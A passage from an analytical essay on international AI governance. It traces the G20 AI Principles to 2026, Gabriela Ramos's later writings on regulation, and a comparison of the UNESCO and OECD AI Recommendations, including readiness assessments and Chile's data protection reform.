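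Later G20 texts partly support the defence. In July 2020, under Saudi Arabia's presidency, the digital ministers declared their support for both sections of the principles, including the recommendations they had only taken note of a year before. Each member also committed to advance the principles "in accordance with national priorities", according to the text published by Eye of Riyadh. The ministers attached examples of national policies. Digital Watch's *G20 Digital Ministers reiterate commitment to promoting human-centred AI* describes these as grouped under headings taken from the recommendations. This was the nearest the G20 came to a follow-up, although the list doesn't show that the principles caused any of the policies.

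China also found the text useful. At the leaders' summit that November, Xi (2020), in *Together, Let Us Fight COVID-19 and Create a Better Future*, proposed a meeting on AI to advance the G20 AI Principles. He would probably not have proposed one to advance the OECD's principles, though the wording is the same. In the same speech he called for the UN to lead on digital issues, so he was not accepting the OECD as the place to write the rules.

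The leaders used their strongest language in Rome in 2021, when they said they would "advance the implementation of the G20 AI Principles". A year later, the digital passage of their declaration did not mention AI, according to the extracts CAIDP collected. Radu (2024), in *The G20 and Global AI Governance*, concluded that work on shared principles had produced "a basic vocabulary" but that governments were far from agreeing on what forms regulation should take.

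By 2025 the G20 was struggling to agree on much. A G20 task force on AI met in Cape Town that September and acknowledged the 2019 principles alongside UNESCO's Recommendation, according to the G20's *Chair's Statement* (2025). Not every member has to agree to the wording of a chair's statement. In November the United States boycotted the leaders' summit in Johannesburg, and the others adopted a declaration without it, AP reported in *Leaders adopt a declaration at the start of South Africa's G20 summit*.

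The United States took over the G20 presidency for 2026 and held a ministerial meeting on innovation in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, in September. The main result was a new text, the G20's *The Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies* (2026). It favours applying existing rules for each sector, limiting new ones to gaps in the law, and considering what is lost by delaying a technology. It doesn't mention the 2019 principles and has no provision like theirs for explaining a decision to the person it harms. In a section of the accompanying statement on using AI in public services, the G20 ministers (2026) "acknowledge" the G20 AI Principles as previous work. They also call on members to "preserve national sovereignty" in governing new technologies.

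US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that "all 20 countries" had agreed and that it took "an enormous amount of work", according to IANS (2026). He was probably not counting South Africa, which President Trump had said he would not invite to the 2026 summit. China agreed, although it accepted only part of a finance ministers' statement issued around the same time, according to MLex's *G20 members agree to innovation statement, split with China on global trade* (2026). TechRepublic's *G20 Backs U.S. Push to Avoid New AI Regulators* (2026) interprets China's agreement as tactical, because both the US and China benefit from weak outside limits on their companies.

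The sceptic is mostly right about obligations, since after seven years the G20 still has no way of checking whether members apply the principles, and its ministers could cite them while promoting a different approach to regulation. But governments that agree on little else have kept referring to the 2019 text, which was the first intergovernmental AI standard for six of them. This is a modest diplomatic gain, and Japan did most of the documented work to achieve it.

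## How Ramos has described the principles, and her work at UNESCO, 2019 to 2026

### From public funding to legislation

Ramos has written often about AI since she left the OECD. Neither her 2017 interview with Japan SPOTLIGHT nor her remarks at Osaka dealt with AI. Her later comments on the 2019 texts are retrospective, and she made them while she was promoting a newer AI agreement and, for part of 2025, running for election.

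At the end of 2022, a few weeks after the release of ChatGPT, Ramos published *AI in the Common Interest* with Mariana Mazzucato, an economist at University College London who works on the role of the state in innovation. They argued that "the era of light-touch self-regulation must end". Their argument was largely about money. Governments invest heavily in AI, they said, but a few companies control the technology and the data. Because taxpayers share the risk, they should also share the rewards, and governments can arrange this by attaching conditions to public funding.

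The two also thought governments had weakened themselves by contracting out so much work. A ministry that buys every system from a supplier never learns to judge what it is buying. They wanted states to be able to develop AI for sensitive uses without depending on companies. They cited UNESCO's Recommendation, the Biden administration's proposed AI Bill of Rights and the European Union's planned legislation as signs of progress. They did not mention the OECD or G20 principles, though Ramos, writing as a UNESCO official, had an obvious reason to cite UNESCO's text first.

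In June 2025 Ramos wrote *From code to cooperation*, an article for the South African newspaper Mail & Guardian about how the G20 and UNESCO could shape ethical AI. She recalled her time as a G20 sherpa and called the G20 the leading forum for economic co-operation, but did not mention the AI principles that its leaders had welcomed while she held that job. This omission is odd, given that she had been central to those principles, and harder to explain than the earlier one. She was then a candidate for Director-General of UNESCO, so she may have kept to the achievement that mattered to voters.

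Her tone in 2025 was also softer than in 2022. She called the UNESCO text a shared vision and "more than a regulation", and praised South Africa's part in it. In her interview with RIS, an Indian research institute, she said it was an illusion to expect ambitious universal agreements when major powers did not support them. She said countries that wanted to act should go ahead without the others. She admitted that "maybe we're not yet governing the big global platforms", but said UNESCO was working with many of them.

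By March 2026 she was asking for much more. The US defence department had listed the AI company Anthropic as a "supply-chain risk" after the company insisted on safeguards against mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. In *Big Tech shouldn't be writing the rules for AI*, Ramos took this dispute as a sign that governance had failed, because a private company was defending limits that governments should have set.

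Her remedy starts with procurement. Public purchasing accounts for about 13% of GDP in OECD countries, so governments can set terms as customers without waiting for a new law, and companies that don't meet those terms lose the business. Contracts can require suppliers to keep data in the country, disclose how algorithms work, test high-risk systems before use and give people a way to challenge harmful decisions.

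She then says that "legislation must follow". She wants firm bans on taking data without consent, on mass surveillance and on using AI for profiling and political manipulation. She also wants governments to ensure that AI systems never receive legal personhood, the status that lets a company own property, sign contracts and be sued in its own name. If an AI system had that status, its maker could argue that the system was responsible for any harm it caused, and the victim might be able to sue only the system, which would have no money to pay damages. Ramos's rule would keep a human being or an institution responsible in every case.

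She defends the EU's AI Act on similar grounds. Drug companies must meet safety standards before selling a medicine, and builders must certify their bridges, so she sees nothing unusual in asking the same of high-risk AI. Her choice of India as a model is less convincing. She praises its Aadhaar biometric identity system for meeting everyday needs at scale, but a national biometric database could also make the surveillance she wants to ban much easier.

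Three more of her articles appeared later in 2026. Arab News published *Governments should govern AI, not own it* in July and *What Amodei's call for an AI pause gets wrong* on 16 September. The second title refers to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who had just published an essay calling for slower AI development and a three-part plan for regulating the industry. Karpf (2026) noted in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that the heads of OpenAI and SpaceX responded favourably, but worried that the AI industry would end up policing itself. In November The Business Times of Singapore ran an article by Ramos under a headline against letting Big Tech alone decide which AI risks people must accept. Newspapers often write their own headlines, but these fit her position in March that elected governments should set the limits.

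### How far this departs from 2019

Most of what Ramos wants from companies was already in the OECD Recommendation. Its values include explaining a decision to the person it harms, managing safety risks and being accountable for how a system works. Her procurement clauses would make these contract terms, which a government could enforce by refusing to pay. This extends the 2019 approach, and the OECD had said its non-binding texts could lead to laws.

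The bans go further than the OECD text, which prohibits no use of AI and recommends that governments make it easier to move the technology from the laboratory into use. Ramos's call for data localisation, or keeping data inside a country's borders, fits the 2019 approach even less well. Japan's main digital theme at Osaka was the free flow of data between countries, and the OECD has promoted such flows for decades. On this point she seems to have revised that approach, or at least to have given up one of its aims for the sake of public control.

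Two of Ramos's most striking demands of 2026, on legal personhood and mass surveillance, come from the UNESCO Recommendation of 2021, which her own department had looked after. The Recommendation tells governments that responsibility must always lie with people or legal entities and that AI systems should not have legal personality themselves. It also rejects the use of AI for mass surveillance. Ramos went further by insisting that governments put both positions into law.

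In the March article, Ramos says that the "same vision" of technological progress guided by democratic values and human rights informed her work on UNESCO's Recommendation and on the OECD's AI Principles. Her biographies mostly credit her with helping the G20 to adopt principles. Here she says more directly, and in her own name, that she worked on the OECD text. But she wrote the article almost seven years later and does not say what the work was. According to the author's note under the article, she "oversaw the development" of the UNESCO text, but for the OECD the note only lists her posts.

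### How UNESCO came to its own text

UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, began work on the Recommendation before Ramos arrived. COMEST, its advisory commission on the ethics of science, produced a preliminary study in 2019. UNESCO's *Recomendación sobre la ética de la inteligencia artificial* (2022), the Spanish edition of the text, records that in November 2019 the member states instructed the Director-General to prepare a Recommendation within two years. A group of outside experts had finished a first version by May 2020, and Ramos took over the organisation's AI ethics work that July, according to Schenker in *Interview Of The Week*.

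Emma Ruttkamp-Bloem, a South African philosopher, chaired that group. In her Mail & Guardian article, Ramos credits Ruttkamp-Bloem with leading the drafting and writes that she herself led UNESCO's work in "developing and deploying" the framework. The two claims are compatible, because the experts revised their draft after Ramos arrived, governments negotiated over it in 2021, and her department had to get it adopted that November. Her job was then to persuade countries to use it. Her role at UNESCO is much better documented than her role in 2019, though she still mostly managed the text rather than wrote it.

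In the same article, Ramos says all 194 member states adopted the Recommendation. The number at the time was 193, as she and Mazzucato wrote in 2022. The United States, which had backed both the OECD and G20 texts, was not a UNESCO member in 2021 and rejoined in 2023.

### The two Recommendations compared

| | OECD Recommendation | UNESCO Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Countries | 42 in 2019; 46 and the European Union by 2024 | 193 in 2021 |
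| Purpose | Trustworthy AI and policies that help it spread | Ethical guidance, mainly on education, science, culture and communication |
| Definition of AI | One definition, revised in 2023 | A working description, with no single definition |
| Values | Five values-based principles | Four values and ten principles |
| Policy | Five recommendations to governments | Eleven policy areas |
| Monitoring | Reports by an OECD committee to the Council | Readiness assessments and reports by member states |

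Neither text is binding. UNESCO asks its members to apply the Recommendation voluntarily, though it suggests legislation as one way of doing so. The most obvious difference between the texts is UNESCO's wider membership. The six G20 countries that had not adhered to the OECD text in 2019, among them China and India, all belong to UNESCO and took part in adopting the Recommendation.

The OECD and UNESCO texts share vocabulary but differ in purpose. The OECD text assumes that countries want AI and tries to make it trustworthy enough to use widely. The UNESCO text is meant to give societies a basis for accepting or rejecting AI technologies. Its preamble expresses respect for the wish of some people not to take part in every technological advance, and it mentions animal welfare, cultural diversity and the effects of AI on the human mind. It also says that poorer countries have had too little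 say in the debate, and insists that ethics should not hold back innovation.

The eleven policy areas include subjects that the OECD text barely touches, such as culture, health and the media. The environment and gender each get a chapter, while the OECD text gives them a few words in its first principle. Gender equality was a theme of Ramos's whole career, and she had more than a year at UNESCO to press for it, so she plausibly influenced the gender chapter. But gender equality is also a long-standing UNESCO priority, so the chapter is weak evidence of her influence, as "inclusive growth" was at the OECD.

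### What UNESCO borrowed

The preamble to the UNESCO text lists UN treaties and UNESCO declarations individually, but acknowledges the work of other intergovernmental organisations, companies and professional bodies only in general terms. It does not name the OECD, so readers can identify any borrowing from the OECD principles only by comparing the wording of the two texts.

The best evidence is in the description of AI. UNESCO describes systems that work with varying degrees of autonomy and lead to results such as prediction and decision-making in material and virtual environments. The OECD's 2019 definition also refers to varying autonomy, and to predictions, recommendations or decisions that influence "real or virtual environments". UNESCO also uses the OECD's term "AI actors" and, like the OECD, ties it to the life cycle of a system, but it defines the group more broadly. It counts anyone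 involved in at least one stage, including the end user, and its life cycle covers financing and dismantling as well as design and operation.

The drafters very probably consulted the OECD text. They did not need Ramos to get it, because it was public and Moez Chakchouk of UNESCO had sat in the OECD's expert group. The first version of the draft also came out before she moved from the OECD to UNESCO.

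Both texts use "transparency and explainability" as a heading, but the principles under it differ. The OECD's principle 1.3 has four aims: that people understand AI in general, know when they are dealing with it, understand its results and can challenge a result that harms them. The UNESCO principle shares the last three. It adds that a person should be able to put their case to a named member of staff, in a company or a public body, with the power to review and correct the decision. It also says that transparency may have to be limited in part to protect privacy or security.

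The addition seems closer to European data protection law than to the OECD text. Since 2018 the EU's General Data Protection Regulation has given people a right to human intervention in some automated decisions and a right to contest them. Transparency was already a widely shared principle by then. Japan included it in its list for the G7 in 2016, along with safety, privacy and accountability, and all four are in the UNESCO text. Agreement on such common principles is little evidence of who copied whom. Most of the values are too general to suggest the OECD as their source, unlike the definition and the term "AI actors".

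### Readiness assessments and the case of Chile

UNESCO mainly uses the readiness assessment to get countries to act on the text. Schenker credits Ramos with launching the programme and says the assessment shows countries how prepared they are to implement AI ethically. A government first agrees to take part and sets up a national team with UNESCO. Local researchers then complete a questionnaire about the country's laws, society and culture, economy, science and education, and technical infrastructure. They answer some questions with statistics and others with a judgement, such as whether the data protection law covers automated decisions. The team discusses the findings with ministries, companies and civil society groups. UNESCO publishes a report on the gaps with recommendations, and the government decides what to do about them.

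Chile is Ramos's favourite example. She told RIS that a Chilean minister used the assessment, found significant gaps in the country's data privacy laws and reformed them "thanks to that process". She called the result "massive", and regretted that the people whose data was now better protected wouldn't know UNESCO had played a part.

The story is too simple, because the reform can't have originated with UNESCO's assessment. Chile's government sent Congress a bill to overhaul the 1999 data protection law in 2017, several years before UNESCO had an assessment to offer, and the bill became law in December 2024. The assessment may have given the minister a useful argument at a late stage, and it may have brought AI into a debate that had started without it.

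In early 2025, Ramos said that 70 countries, a little over a third of UNESCO's members, were doing assessments. She said that ministers from countries such as Chile, Kenya, Mozambique and Cambodia were learning from one another's reforms, which she thought worked better than advice from rich countries to poor ones. A few months later, she wrote in the Mail & Guardian that the Recommendation was "already guiding national strategies in more than 70 countries". This is a stronger claim, because some of the 70 were presumably still filling in the questionnaire and had not necessarily changed their strategies.

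UNESCO is still working out how to put AI principles into practice. It held its fourth global forum on AI ethics in Riyadh in September 2026. Yang (2026) reported in *UNESCO's AI ethics forum opens in Riyadh, calls for practical governance* that UNESCO's deputy director-general, Asa Regner, told delegates that governance "struggles to keep pace" with AI. The head of Saudi Arabia's AI authority wanted common principles, with policies that each country would fit to its own priorities and culture.

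One objection to the assessments is that they look at laws and institutions more than at what happens to people. A country could have a modern privacy law, an ethics committee and a national strategy, and still run a welfare algorithm that wrongly cuts off families' benefits. The same objection applies to the OECD.AI Index, which the OECD presents as a measure of countries' progress in implementing its Recommendation.

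Ramos has defended this kind of measurement when discussing her work on racism. She told RIS that she did not want to document wrongdoing country by country, because it turned into finger-pointing. She preferred to measure "effort and intention, not just quantity of harm", by asking whether governments had the right laws, could enforce them and were paying for education. Her argument also applies fairly well to AI. Governments take part voluntarily, and few would agree to a public list of their failures. Laws are also easier to check than harms, which often go unrecorded when nobody knows that an algorithm made the decision.

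It is a good reason to begin with laws, but not to stop there. Ramos conceded in the same interview that international institutions "need better impact metrics". For Chile, a first metric would be how many people use the new law to challenge an automated decision, and how many of them win.
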